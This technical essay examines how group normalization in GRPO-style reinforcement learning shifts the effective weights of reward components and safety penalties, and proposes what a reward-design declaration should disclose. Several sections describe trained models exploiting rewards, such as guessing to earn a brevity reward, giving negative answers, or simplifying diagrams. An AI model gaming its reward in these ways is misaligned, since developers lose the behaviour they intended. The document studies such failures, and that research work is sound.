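Suppose a safety check scores a violation as 1 and a clean response as 0, and a fraction q of the group violates the rule. By the earlier formula for the spread of a pass-or-fail reward, each violator's distance from the mean, in standard deviations, is:

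(1 − q) / √(q(1 − q)) = √((1 − q) / q)

When scores are normalized within a group, the penalty on each violator gets weaker as violations become more common. In a group of 16 responses, a single violator's score is 3.87 standard deviations from the mean. If eight responses violate the rule, each violator's score is only 1 standard deviation from the mean, and if all 16 do, their scores are equal and the penalty vanishes. For 16 evenly spaced style scores, the best and worst are 1.6 standard deviations from the mean.

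The severity of a violation also cancels out. If the lone violator gets a penalty of 0.05 for a minor lapse instead of 1, that penalty is still 3.87 standard deviations from the mean.

How far a value can lie from the mean also depends on which values the code pools. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, trained agents on simulated household tasks with four attempts per task. The code computed one mean and standard deviation over all the steps in the four attempts, up to 200 in total, so a single unusual step could be about 14 standard deviations from the mean. If the code had instead pooled one value per attempt, the maximum would have been below 2.

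Rare violations occur in few groups, which partly offsets their strength. Zheng, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Make Sparse Rewards Count*, show that under component-first standardization, the sum of a reward's squared advantages over a batch is proportional to the share of groups in which it varies. For a pass-or-fail reward with success rate p and groups of G responses, that share is on average:

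1 − pᴳ − (1 − p)ᴳ

If 1% of responses violate a rule, the penalty varies in 15% of groups of 16, while a correctness reward with a 50% success rate varies in nearly all of them. When both are normalized within each group and weighted equally, the penalty's sum of squares is 15% of the correctness reward's, compared with 4% for raw scores. Zheng and colleagues propose to even out these sums by multiplying rewards that vary in few groups by a capped factor. Without the cap, the factor here would be 2.6, which would raise the size of a lone violator's normalized penalty to about 10. The method sped up learning in their tests on format, correctness and length rewards, but they did not test it on safety penalties.

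Standardizing the summed reward within a group also cancels the penalty for a violation that every response shares. Suppose four answers all reveal a customer's password, two of them are correct and earn a reward of 1, and the penalty is 5. The totals are −4, −4, −5 and −5, and the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1, the same as they would be without the penalty. The algorithm therefore makes the two correct answers more likely, even though they reveal the password. Omitting the division by the standard deviation doesn't help, because subtracting the group mean already removes the penalty.

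A baseline from outside the group can preserve the training signal when every response in the group fails. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) replaces the advantage for a pass-or-fail reward r with 2r − 1, so a failure always gets −1. In one Dr. GRPO run with groups of four, 69% of the logged groups gave no gradient. The replacement scored 45.4 percentage points higher than Dr. GRPO at that group size, but only about 4 points higher with groups of eight. Negative advantages alone discourage failed responses without identifying a better one, so they may help less when the model never produces a passing response.

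The opposite problem arises when every response fails the main task, because a small penalty can then account for all the variation in reward. Wang's agents received 10 for success and lost 0.1 for an invalid action. Runs with only these two terms trained normally, even though standardization could enlarge the penalty in groups where every attempt failed. When Wang added a small reward for predicting the next observation, the success rate fell to 1% or less at coefficients of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1. Removing only the division by the standard deviation restored normal performance. How much harm such amplification does therefore depends on what the small term encourages.

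### OCRia-1's penalties

Rangapur and colleagues saw a penalty harm the behaviour it was meant to protect. Their document-transcription model, OCRia-1, has 34 reward components, 12 of which are penalties. Each penalty is zero unless the output has a particular error, such as repeated text, an unfinished table or two tables merged into one.

The formatting score measures only how many of the page's formatting marks the output reproduces, so a model could raise it by styling every line. One penalty discourages this by applying when the output has more styling than the page.

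Standardizing each component separately is the usual remedy when one dominates the ranking, as formatting did within ten steps in the run mentioned earlier. But Rangapur and colleagues found that this gave the penalties as much influence as the scores they protect. In a training run that standardized components this way, the model removed formatting markup to avoid the formatting penalty. Its formatting score collapsed, and its overall score fell too.

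An example in which only one response incurs the penalty shows why this is plausible. OCRia-1's training used 12 responses per page. Suppose formatting has a weight of 0.2 and the penalty a weight of 0.1, and one heavily styled response scores 1 standard deviation above average on formatting. If only that response incurs the penalty, it gains 0.20 from formatting and loses 0.33 from the penalty, so the combined reward favors less styling even if the excess was slight.

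The revised scheme makes four changes:

1. It leaves the penalties out of the set of standardized components.
2. It puts a floor under each group's standard deviation.
3. It clips the standardized scores.
4. It blends the result with the ordinary advantage of the weighted reward.

On stored groups of responses, the scheme removed the penalties' share of the gradient and raised the shares of the chart and table components. Rangapur and colleagues tested it only offline and did not train OCRia-1 with it, so their results show how the scheme divides the gradient, but not whether the weakened penalties would still stop a model from repeating text or styling every line.

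A declaration of this scheme would have to list the excluded components and give the floor, the clipping limit and the blending proportions. The OCRia-1 report describes every component but doesn't give the weights, which vary by run. The final model is an average of several checkpoints, so an outsider would also need the weights for each run that contributed to it.

### Lagrange multipliers

Instead of choosing a penalty's weight, a developer can choose how much violation to allow and let the algorithm find the weight. The aim is then to maximize the average reward J_R while keeping the average cost J_C at or below a limit d. A Lagrange multiplier λ combines the two requirements:

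J_R − λ(J_C − d)

The policy learns to increase this quantity, while a separate rule adjusts the multiplier:

λ ← max(0, λ + α(average cost − d))

The multiplier rises while the cost exceeds the limit and falls while the cost is below it. *SafeDojo* (2026) uses this rule to train robot arms to avoid collisions, with a cost limit of d = 0.2, a step size of α = 0.05 and groups of 16. If the average cost stayed at 0.6, a multiplier starting at zero would rise by 0.02 per update and reach 1 after 50 updates.

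A declaration for such a method needs to state the limit, the step size α, the multiplier's starting value and any cap on it, and include a log of the multiplier's values. It also needs to define the cost. In *SafeDojo*, the cost is the average predicted contact probability over an attempt's 16 riskiest steps, so a limit of 0.2 does not mean that 20% of attempts may end in a collision.

Girgis and colleagues use costs of 0 or 1 in Constrained GRPO, so each limit is a maximum violation rate. They also make the weights of the main reward and the constraints sum to 1, so raising one weight lowers the others.

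### The shared denominator

Theorem 4.1 of Girgis and colleagues describes how the total-first update responds to a change in the multipliers. Write the update from one group as g = D/σ, where D is the weighted sum of the components' gradient terms and σ is the standard deviation of the weighted total S. Before accounting for the rule that the weights sum to 1, the response to the multiplier of constraint k is:

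∂g/∂λₖ = −Nₖ/σ + (D/σ³) · Cov(S, Cₖ)

Nₖ is the gradient term for the constraint's cost Cₖ. The first part is the intended effect of a stronger constraint, and the second arises because the multiplier also changes σ. Girgis and colleagues conclude that changing one multiplier also affects the relative contribution of the other components, and that the update changes "both in magnitude and in direction".

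For a single group, the denominator cannot cause the change in direction. Since g = D/σ, the second part equals g · Cov(S, Cₖ)/σ², which is a multiple of the current update and so can change only its length. The direction changes only because the numerator mixes the components differently, as it would under any method that changes weights.

The denominator can change the direction once the code adds up several groups. Suppose that on prompt 1, half of the responses succeed and half violate a rule, with no correlation between the two. On prompt 2, half succeed and none violate the rule. If success has a weight of 1 and a violation a weight of −λ, the weights per point after total-first standardization are:

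| Component | λ = 1 | λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Violation, prompt 1 | −1.41 | −1.90 |
| Success, prompt 1 | 1.41 | 0.63 |
| Success, prompt 2 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Tripling the multiplier λ strengthens the penalty by only 34%. It also cuts the weight of success by more than half on prompt 1 but not on prompt 2, so the summed update shifts towards improving success on prompt 2. The penalty cannot exceed 2.00 per violation here, however large λ becomes. A constraint that responses violate on only a few prompts can therefore influence the whole batch only up to a limit.

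When the weights must sum to 1, a strong constraint pushes the main reward's weight towards zero. But the main reward keeps its full influence on prompt 2, because it is the only term that varies there and normalization cancels its weight.

Constrained GRPO fixes this by using the component-first order, with the multipliers as weights. In the example, tripling λ then triples the penalty, from 2 to 6 per violation, and leaves success at 2 on both prompts. However, a lone violator still ends up far from its group's mean. Girgis and colleagues acknowledge that this order does not exactly preserve the original constrained objective. In that objective, a violation subtracts λ units of reward, whereas here the amount also depends on how much the reward and the constraint cost vary within the group.

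### Results in three tasks

In the first task, an agent on a 10 × 10 grid had to reach a goal without stepping on lava or letting its battery run low. The limit for each violation was 1%. Over five random seeds, training was steadier with component-first standardization, and the violation rates rose towards the limit, as the objective allows. With total-first standardization, the rates fell almost to zero and stayed there, even though the multipliers were small.

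In separate runs with fixed weights, a lava weight of just 0.01 nearly eliminated lava visits under total-first normalization, while component-first normalization gave more gradual control. Total-first normalization may have cancelled the small weight in groups where every attempt reached the goal or none did, because only the penalties varied in those groups.

In the driving task, total-first standardization enforced a constraint too weakly. Girgis and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model to plan a car's path, with targets of 99% for avoiding at-fault collisions, staying in the drivable area and following the driving direction. The multiplier for the drivable area rose almost to its maximum and the main reward's weight approached zero. Compliance with the drivable-area constraint still missed the target, while progress along the route, part of the main reward, kept increasing.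 We would expect this from the example above if many groups had no variation in the constraints. With the component-first version, compliance improved within about 1,000 steps, and progress fell as the main reward's weight fell.

| Method | Stayed in drivable area | No at-fault collision | Overall score, real scenes | Overall score, synthetic scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 78.9% | 95.3% | 0.651 | 0.444 |
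| Constrained GRPO, total-first | 88.7% | 95.5% | 0.743 | 0.436 |
| Constrained GRPO, component-first | 92.8% | 95.7% | 0.774 | 0.516 |
| PPO with Lagrange multipliers | 89.1% | 98.6% | 0.737 | 0.536 |

The first two columns are for real scenes. None of the methods reached 99% on either constraint. PPO had fewer collisions than either version of Constrained GRPO.

For school mathematics, the main reward was for short answers, and the constraints were correctness, format and whole-number answers. Component-first standardization raised accuracy from 64.0% to 71.2% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, from 75.1% to 80.2% for a 3-billion-parameter model, and from 73.1% to 88.7% for a 7-billion-parameter model. The largest model's answers averaged 257 tokens with component-first standardization, compared with 120 with total-first standardization.

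GDPO also standardizes each reward first, but with the largest model it reached only 76.8% accuracy, and its answers were 127 tokens long. The adaptive multipliers therefore probably mattered as well as the order of operations. PPO with multipliers was slightly more accurate at that size (89.1%) but much less accurate at the two smaller sizes. No comparison included a version that subtracts the group mean without dividing, which would also remove the shared denominator.

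### Ways to preserve a penalty's strength

The table shows how much a pass-or-fail penalty adds to each violator's advantage in a group of 16. The declared weight is 1 in every row except the second, where it is 10. In that row, the other rewards are uncorrelated with the violations and together have a standard deviation of 0.58.

| Treatment of the penalty | 1 violator | 8 violators | 16 violators | What a declaration must state |
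|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standardized within the group | −3.87 | −1.00 | 0 | Group size and what the code pools |
| Added raw, then the total standardized | −3.77 | −0.99 | 0 | Both normalization steps and the spread of the other rewards |
| Standardized with a floor of 0.5 | −1.88 | −1.00 | 0 | The floor and whether it applies to the component or the total |
| Group mean subtracted, fixed scale of 1 | −0.94 | −0.50 | 0 | The scale and how the developer chose it |
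| Subtracted after standardization | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 | The weight in units of advantage and any later normalization |

The second row follows the design in *PersonalPlan* (Wen, Cao and colleagues, 2026), which trained models to write tutoring plans for people learning to program. Its code standardizes three graded rewards, then subtracts 10 from the score of any plan that cannot run, for example because its steps depend on one another in a circle. The code leaves this penalty unstandardized so that it keeps its absolute size. But GRPO then standardizes the total, which gives nearly the same values as standardizing the penalty itself.

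When a group contains one invalid plan, raising the penalty from 10 to 100 would barely change that plan's value, from −3.77 to −3.87. It would mostly weaken the other rewards, shrinking the differences between valid plans from 23% of their usual size to about 2%. Wen and colleagues chose 10 partly for this reason.

Earlier versions penalized plans that had no step for the learner to respond to or no step that used a coding tool. Whole groups of plans failed these checks, so the training signal disappeared. The researchers moved both requirements into the graded rewards, where plans can differ in how far they comply.

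A floor under the standard deviation mainly restores the difference between mild and severe violations. With a floor of 0.1, the lone violator gets −0.47 instead of −3.87 if its penalty is 0.05, but still gets −3.87 if its penalty is 1. A floor of 0.5 makes the divisor a constant 0.5 for any pass-or-fail check, because the standard deviation of such a check never exceeds 0.5.

Taking the scale from a wider set of data can help or hurt. *TRiMS* (2026), a paper on shortening a model's reasoning, subtracts the group mean but divides by the batch's standard deviation, so that groups with one rare success don't produce very large updates. This works if other groups in the batch vary more. For a separate penalty of 1 that applies to 1% of responses, the batch's standard deviation is only about 0.1, and a lone violator in a group of 16 would get an advantage of about −9.4. Frozen statistics can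 have the same problem, so a developer should choose the fixed scale directly for rare penalties.

Only the last treatment in the table keeps the penalty when every response violates the rule. Rownak, Bhatti and Ahmed (2026) used it in *Ranking-Augmented On-Policy Optimization with Adaptive Advantage-Normalization for Constrained Control* to train a hybrid-vehicle controller that had to finish each trip with the battery within 0.2 percentage points of 55% charge. They standardized the returns with a floor, then subtracted a penalty that grew with the violation, up to a limit. Even if every trip misses the target, larger misses can get lower advantages.

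In the last fifth of training, 75.4% of trips met the target, compared with 27.4% for PPO with Lagrange multipliers. The method has several other parts, so the placement of the penalty may account for only some of this gain. Its two adaptive weights spent most of the training at or near their caps because the controller never sustained the target success rate of 99%. In such a run, the constraint's strength depends more on the caps than on the target success rate.

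In a test with one random seed, raising the cap on the multiplier from 100 to 350 increased the success rate from 39.8% to 79.7%, but raising it further to 1,000 lowered the rate to 49.2%. Rownak and colleagues also add a bonus of 0.5 to the advantage of each successful trip. A bonus of 1.0, about one standard deviation of the normalized advantages, made training collapse.

A hard gate sits outside the sum and multiplies the other scores by zero or a small factor. A violation then removes all or most of the score the response would otherwise have received, so the penalty has no fixed weight. Girgis and colleagues use an overall driving score of this kind, which drops to zero after one collision or departure from the drivable area. When they trained with GRPO directly on this score, the result on real scenes fell from 0.651 before reinforcement learning to 0.612. If every response in a group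 breaks such a rule, all of them score zero and the group provides no signal about the task either.

OCRia-1 uses softer gates on seven content scores. An output less than about a fifth as long as the reference keeps 30% of its content credit, and this share rises to 100% at about three fifths of the reference's length. Rangapur and colleagues use no separate penalty for short outputs, because such a penalty could give an empty output a higher reward than half a page. A gate's declaration must list the components it multiplies, the thresholds and the factor at each level. It must also state whether the code standardizes the gated scores afterwards, which would rescale the gate's effect as well.

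## Testing whether the weights predict the trained behaviour

The calculations so far show how much each component counts in an update, but not how much training on it will change the model. A component with a large effective weight can change almost nothing, and one with a small effective weight can dominate training. Someone who reads "0.8 correctness, 0.2 style" probably wants to know how the trained model will behave, which only experiments can show.

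### Why weight in the update and effect on behaviour differ

Some rewards are much easier to earn than others. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) analyses a policy that can either guess or reason at length. Guessing always earns a brevity reward, while reasoning earns a correctness reward with probability ρ. If each reward is worth 1 and no answer earns both, guessing earns 1 on average and reasoning earns ρ. The paper proves that GRPO's average update then leads any starting policy to guessing, unless reasoning always succeeds. With weights of 0.9 for correctness and 0.1 for brevity, guessing still earns more on average on problems where reasoning succeeds less than one time in nine.

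The same declared weights can produce opposite results in different models. Li, Woo and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models on mathematics problems, with one reward for correctness and a second for giving a negative number as the final answer, which is right for only about 5% of problems. The weights were 0.9 for correctness and 0.1 for negative answers. The 4-billion-parameter model solved 61.6% of test problems within four attempts, close to the 63.4% it reached when trained on correctness alone. The 1.7-billion-parameter model gave negative answers 99.9% of the time and solved 4.0%, compared with 48.1% when trained on correctness alone.

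On the smaller model, the researchers also tried weights from 0.1 to 0.5 for the second reward. In every run, the model ended up giving almost only negative answers, and a lower weight only delayed this. At equal weights, removing GRPO's division by the standard deviation did not prevent it either, so the cancellation of small weights cannot be the only cause.

A reward that the model has already mastered can have weight without much effect on what it learns. In an example from He and colleagues, four responses score within about 0.03 of 1 on a mastered reward, and only the first scores anything on a new reward, 0.04. The differences in the mastered reward cancel the first response's lead, so its advantage is 0, while a response that scored nothing on the new reward gets +1.63. If those differences are random, they average out over many groups and the model learns little from them.

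Early saturation may also explain why Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, got similar models from quite different weights. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model with pass-or-fail rewards for accuracy, conciseness and clarity. Changing the weights from 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 to 0.25, 0.375 and 0.375 cut the weight of accuracy relative to conciseness by a factor of three. With GRPO, accuracy was 83.2% under the first weights and 83.7% under the second, and the average length was 701 and 650 tokens. With REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm, length fell more, from 837 to 676 tokens. These figures average the best trade-offs found during each run, so they may hide some differences between the final models.

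Training on one reward component also affects the behaviour that correlated components measure. When Li, Woo and colleagues trained the smaller model on correctness alone, its answers shrank from 479 to 328 tokens, although brevity had no weight. The effect of a brevity reward should therefore be measured against a run in which that reward's weight is zero, because a comparison with the untrained model would include shortening that happens without the reward.

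A reward that every response fails to earn gives no signal at any weight. *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (Razin, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) proves that the size of a prompt's expected gradient is at most proportional to σ^(2/3), where σ is the standard deviation of the prompt's rewards, even if the average reward is low. GRPO's division by the standard deviation can magnify a small difference in reward between responses but cannot create one. If 1 response in 1,000 passes a check, only 1.6% of groups of 16 responses contain a pass, whatever the check's weight.

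In three of seven text-generation datasets, Razin and colleagues found many prompts whose rewards were low and almost constant, and reinforcement learning barely improved the rewards on those prompts. A short phase of supervised training before reinforcement learning helped more than a higher learning rate. On some datasets, reinforcement learning after supervised training on 1% of the prompts reached 96% of the reward it reached after supervised training on all of them.

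### GDPO's weight sweep

Liu and colleagues tested whether a lower weight on length would make a model prioritize correctness. They trained DeepSeek-R1-7B on mathematics with GRPO and with GDPO, which standardizes each reward separately. They kept the weight on correctness at 1 and set the weight on staying within 4,000 tokens to 1.0, 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25. They repeated the sweep with a conditioned length reward, which a response earns only if it is correct. The table gives the share of over-long answers on AIME, followed by accuracy. Before training, 85.6% of answers were over-long and accuracy was 55.4%.

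| Length weight | GRPO | GDPO | GRPO, conditioned | GDPO, conditioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2.1% / 50.2% | 0.2% / 53.1% | 29.2% / 53.3% | 12.3% / 57.7% |
| 0.75 | 2.5% / 51.2% | 1.5% / 54.4% | 38.3% / 55.5% | 31.9% / 56.0% |
| 0.5 | 2.3% / 52.1% | 0.8% / 53.8% | 43.8% / 56.5% | 32.1% / 57.7% |
| 0.25 | 4.9% / 53.3% | 3.9% / 54.7% | 51.2% / 56.8% | 32.8% / 57.7% |

With the ordinary length reward, cutting the weight to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed the share of over-long answers. The test set has 30 problems and the researchers sampled 16 answers to each, so the difference between 2.1% and 2.5% is about two answers. Only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect, and even then training still removed about 95% of the over-long answers.

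The likely explanation for this is the one Liu and colleagues give, that the length limit is much easier to satisfy than correctness. Once nearly all answers are short enough, lowering the length reward's weight has little effect. GRPO's cancellation of small weights could also explain part of the result, but GDPO gave much the same result even though it keeps the declared ratio per standard deviation when both rewards vary.

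Under GRPO, AIME accuracy rose steadily from 50.2% to 53.3% as the length weight fell, though average accuracy over all five test sets rose by only half a point. The weight therefore had some effect, but mostly not on the behaviour it was supposed to control.

### Paying for brevity only when the answer is correct

If the length reward has weight w and is given only for correct answers, a short correct answer receives 1 + w, a long correct one receives 1, and a wrong one receives 0. No positive w can make a short wrong answer score higher than a long correct one, so w affects only the ranking among correct answers.

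The weights then predicted behaviour better. Under GRPO, the share of over-long AIME answers rose at every step of the sweep, from 29.2% to 51.2%. Under GDPO, almost all of the increase on AIME came with the first cut, from 12.3% to 31.9%, although Liu and colleagues describe the increase as steady for both methods. They report five runs per setting for tool calling but don't report how many they did for mathematics, so that jump may be partly chance. On MATH, an easier test set, GDPO's share rose more evenly, from 1.4% to 5.1%.

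The condition also makes the length weight w affect the reward for being correct. If half of the correct answers are short, a correct answer earns 1 + 0.5w more than a wrong one on average. Cutting w from 1 to 0.25 lowers that difference from 1.5 to 1.125. A declaration that lists only "correctness 1, length 0.25" would not show this effect.

Li, Woo and colleagues propose the same kind of reward, divided by a constant that GRPO's standardization cancels. With equal weights, a limit of 200 tokens and no condition, the 4-billion-parameter model made nine-token guesses and solved 22.0% of problems within four attempts. With the condition, it solved 58.1% and its answers averaged 175 tokens. When trained on correctness alone, it solved 63.4% and averaged 310 tokens.

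### Changing only a normalization formula

Massoudi, Apaza and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Inference-Time Search*, kept the declared weights and changed the normalizer. They trained a 14-billion-parameter coding model with GRPO to write programs that choose a valuable set of items under strict constraints. The weights were 0.1 for format, 0.2 for code that runs properly and 0.7 for the quality of the solution. To put quality on a scale from 0 to 1, the code divides the raw score by an estimate of the best possible score:

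quality = raw score / (W + I)

W estimates how much the individual items can contribute, and I estimates how much pairs of items can add. The original formula for I multiplies the average positive pair value by the number of pairs that can count. The altered formula adds up the largest positive pair values, up to the same number of pairs.

Suppose the positive pair values are 2, 4, 6 and 20, at most three pairs can count, and W is 6. The original formula multiplies the mean value by three, so I = 8 × 3 = 24. The altered formula adds the three largest values, so I = 20 + 6 + 4 = 30. The denominator, I + W, therefore rises from 30 to 36, and a raw score of 18 falls from 0.6 to 0.5. Each raw point loses a sixth of its weight before GRPO standardizes the total. The two formulas agree on problems where every positive pair can count, so the size of the change depends on the problem.

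Everything else stayed the same, including the prompt, the reward weights and the training budget. The share of test problems on which the program satisfied every constraint fell from 97.8% to 70.4% on average over three seeds. The three runs scored 57.5%, 55.2% and 98.5%, so two fell sharply and one did not fall.

Of the 888 failures, 829 broke a constraint. This may be because any violation sets the quality score to zero, so that score also provides most of the reward for obeying the constraints. In the example, the altered formula lowers the quality score's contribution from 0.42 to 0.35, while the separate reward for obeying the constraints is at most 0.1. However, GRPO's division would restore much of the lost scale, so this explanation is uncertain.

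Three seeds per formula are enough to show that a run with the altered formula can go badly wrong, but not how often this happens or how large the average loss is. If both formulas were equally likely to produce a failed run, two failures among six runs would both come from the altered formula one time in five. With six seeds per formula and four failures, all under the altered formula, that chance would be 3%. The experiment is still good evidence that a declaration should include the normalization formula.

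### Sweeps with clearer and stranger results

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) found in *When Rewards Disagree* that behaviour responded more regularly to the weight on a length reward. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model with GRPO to find events in videos, using rewards for format, accuracy and length, and averaged each result over three seeds. Accuracy here is the share of answers that overlap the correct time span by at least half.

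| Weights (format, accuracy, length) | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 0 | 42.1% | 1,180 |
| 1, 2, 1 | 42.9% | 931 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 40.6% | 846 |
| 1, 2, 4 | 37.8% | 468 |

Three of the four runs differ only in the length weight. The run with equal weights also doubles the weight of format relative to accuracy, although Li, Guo and colleagues present all four as points along a single ratio. In the other three, answers get shorter as the length weight rises, while accuracy first rises slightly and then falls. Li, Guo and colleagues report the standard deviation between seeds for two settings, where it was about 0.3 points for accuracy and 12 to 14 tokens for length, so the large differences are unlikely to be chance.

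*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* reports a similar pattern for its length penalty. As the penalty weakened, answers lengthened smoothly, while task performance improved and then levelled off. *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025) found that token counts generally fell as the penalty rose, but the best penalty setting was 2 for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 4 for a 7-billion-parameter one. The paper had abandoned GRPO because standardization magnified the penalty when all answers were correct, so length fell too fast.

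A higher weight on a quality can even make that quality worse, so an auditor who knows only the weights may predict the wrong direction of change. *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* reports that a reward with 60% of its weight on correct diagram syntax produced a syntax score of 0.662, compared with 0.926 for the baseline reward. Whichever quality they emphasized, all the weighted rewards led the Qwen model to produce diagrams that were easier to read but broke more rules. The paper suggests that simplifying the diagrams was the easiest way to gain reward.

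### How to test a declaration

A useful test changes as little as possible between runs:

1. Choose the behaviours to measure and test them on new prompts. Include a run with the component's weight set to zero.
2. Vary one weight at a time. Under GRPO, multiplying all the weights by the same number has almost no effect, so three weights give only two ratios to test, as Li, Guo and colleagues note.
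3. Keep the normalizer fixed, including its formula, the data from which it estimates the scale, any clipping and any filter on groups. Keep β and the group size fixed too.
4. Run several seeds, use the same ones for every setting, and report each result as well as the average.
5. Train until the behaviour levels off, because a lower weight may only delay a takeover.
6. Plot the behaviour against the effective weight, calculated from the logged scores.

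The last step matters because the declared weight can change much more than the effective one. Suppose half of the groups resemble the four-response example and the other half contain only wrong answers that vary in style. Correctness keeps its declared weight of 0.8, and the code standardizes the total within each group. The table shows style's weight per standard deviation.

| Declared style weight | Four-response example | All answers wrong | Average |
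|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| 0.05 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.65 |

Cutting the declared style weight to a quarter of its value lowers its average effective weight by only 35%. A plot against the declared weight would therefore make the model seem unresponsive to style, because the style reward lost less influence than the cut in declared weight would imply. Changing the declared style weight also changes the other effective weights. In the four-response example, lowering it from 0.2 to 0.1 reduces σ_total from 0.447 to 0.361, which raises the effective weight on correctness from 1.79 to 2.22 per point.

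However, the effective weight depends partly on training. If a strong length reward quickly makes every answer short, the length scores stop varying and their average weight over the run looks small. It is therefore better to calculate the effective weight from the first few steps, when all runs still produce similar responses, and to show later changes separately.

To test a new normalizer, a developer can use stored scores to find declared weights that give about the same effective weights as before, then train one model with the old declared weights and another with the adjusted ones. If the adjustment restores the original behaviour, the balance between components probably caused the change. If it doesn't, the cause may be something the effective weights don't capture, such as how much each prompt counts.

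## Writing a declaration that fixes the effective weights

An outsider can run these tests only after reproducing the developer's normalizer, clipping and KL penalty. Published descriptions of training often omit some of these, so readers have to guess them from the training library's defaults.

### What developers disclose now

The OCRia-1 report by Rangapur and colleagues explains all 34 components of its reward and gives the formula that combines them, but a reader still can't calculate any of the effective weights.

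| Subject | What the report gives | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Components | A description of each, scored from 0 to 1 | Typical scores and their spread |
| Weights | The formula that uses them | The values |
| Length gates | Exact thresholds | Which runs used them, since the gates can differ between runs |
| Normalization | The name GRPO | Whether the code divides by the standard deviation, and the value of ε |
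| Automatic reweighting | Formula, warm-up and lower limit | Which panels were exempt |
| KL penalty | Its place in the loss and a β of 0.04 | The estimator |
| Code | The library, verl | The version and settings |

The list of components also includes a table-structure measure that the researchers switched off in the reported runs, so its real weight was zero.

Gaps like these are hard to interpret. Rangapur and colleagues compared their reward with the published accounts of four other document-reading models. For three of the four, they could write only that the account described no penalties, and they note that the models may have had some anyway. A declaration should therefore list "none" for any step that was not used.

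Some developers report how they depart from a standard method. According to Liu and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3.2 uses GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, the manual for GRPO in the TRL library, credits two further changes to the DeepSeek-V3.2 paper. One corrects the KL estimate, and the other excludes responses with a negative advantage and a high KL divergence. A reader who knew only that the model was trained with GRPO would not know about these three changes.

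Annex XI of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document their training methods, their main design choices, what the model is designed to optimize for and the relevance of the different parameters. The Model Documentation Form in the EU's code of practice uses much the same wording. "Parameters" could be read to include reward weights, but neither text mentions weights, normalization or clipping, so "a weighted reward for correctness and style" might be an acceptable description.

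### How library defaults fill the gaps

The table compares TRL, verl and NeMo RL, the library described in NVIDIA's *An In-depth Walkthrough of GRPO in NeMo RL*.

| | TRL | verl | NeMo RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of operations | Total-first by default, component-first as an option | Total-first with GRPO, component-first with GDPO | Total-first with GRPO, component-first with GDPO |
| Default component weights | 1.0 each | 1.0 each with GDPO | 1.0 each with GDPO |
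| How weights match components | Order of the reward functions | Order of a list of names | Alphabetical order of the names |

NeMo RL matches weights to reward components in alphabetical order, so renaming a component can swap the weights. If the weights are 0.8 and 0.2 and the components are named "correctness" and "style", correctness gets 0.8. If a developer then renames correctness to "validity", style comes first and gets 0.8 instead. The library checks the number of weights but can't detect this swap. A declaration should therefore attach each weight to a component's name.

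Defaults also change between versions, so "TRL's GRPO with default settings" can mean quite different objectives. Version 0.14.0 of Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* summed the rewards without weights, used a β of 0.04 and averaged the loss within each response. The current version accepts weights, sets β to 0 and averages over all tokens in the batch. In an example from NVIDIA with one response of 10 tokens and one of 1,000, the change in averaging raises the longer response's share of the influence from half to about 99%.

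In version 0.14.0, the logged `reward_std` was the average standard deviation within groups, but now it is the standard deviation over the whole batch. For the earlier batch of two prompts, the old definition gives 0.27 and the new one gives 0.41. GRPO divides by each group's own standard deviation, not by either of these values.

The name of an algorithm doesn't specify the normalization either. TRL's GRPO uses the group's mean and standard deviation by default, while the GRPO settings in inclusionAI's documentation for its AReaL library standardize advantages over the batch. An NVIDIA tutorial describes NeMo RL's `normalize_rewards` option as working across the batch, but the walkthrough refers to a standard deviation for each prompt. The choice between normalizing by prompt and by batch changed style's weight per point by a factor of four on the second prompt of the earlier batch.

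A single setting can also undo the order that a name implies. verl's *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)* lists setting `norm_adv_by_std_in_grpo` to False among the changes that turn GRPO into Dr. GRPO. verl's GDPO code uses the same setting. When it is False, the code subtracts each component's mean without dividing by its standard deviation, so the declared ratio applies per point. Response 1 in the four-response example then gets −0.2 before the batch step instead of +0.53, although the configuration still reads "gdpo".

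verl's GDPO code also takes the component scores directly and ignores the combined reward. If an earlier step had subtracted a KL penalty from that combined reward, the penalty would have no effect on the advantage.

Option names can mislead too. Hugging Face's *RLOO Trainer* notes that an old option called `normalize_reward` actually normalized the advantages. In RLOO, the advantages already include the KL penalty, so the option kept the declared balance between reward and penalty. Standardizing the reward alone would have changed that balance.

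The small constant ε added to the standard deviation also differs. It is 0.0001 in the TRL 0.18.0 code shown in NVIDIA's *DLER GDPO* and 0.000001 in verl. If the brevity term from the earlier all-correct group had a declared weight of 0.0001, its weight per standard deviation would be 0.18 in TRL and 0.96 in verl.

Finally, the library named in a declaration may not have calculated the advantages. For example, rLLM can run on top of verl and has a setting that replaces verl's advantages with its own. Documentation can also be inconsistent. For responses generated with vLLM, TRL's list of defaults gives a mode that drops whole responses, but the explanation below it gives a different default. A declaration should therefore include the configuration the code actually used, with every default filled in.

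### The declaration, field by field

The last column lists the earlier tests that make each field necessary. Test 1 concerns the ratio between components, test 2 the balance between prompts, test 3 the balance with terms outside the normalizer, and test 4 changes over time.

| Field | What to state | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| Components | Name, scorer version, possible range, prompts covered, and the score when there is nothing to assess | 1, 2 |
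| Raw scores | Mean and spread within groups, correlations, and the share of groups in which each component varies | 1, 2 |
| Formula | Every operation from raw score to loss, in order, with the weights | 1, 2, 3 |
| Statistics | Which scores the code pools, and when it updates the mean and standard deviation | 1, 2, 4 |
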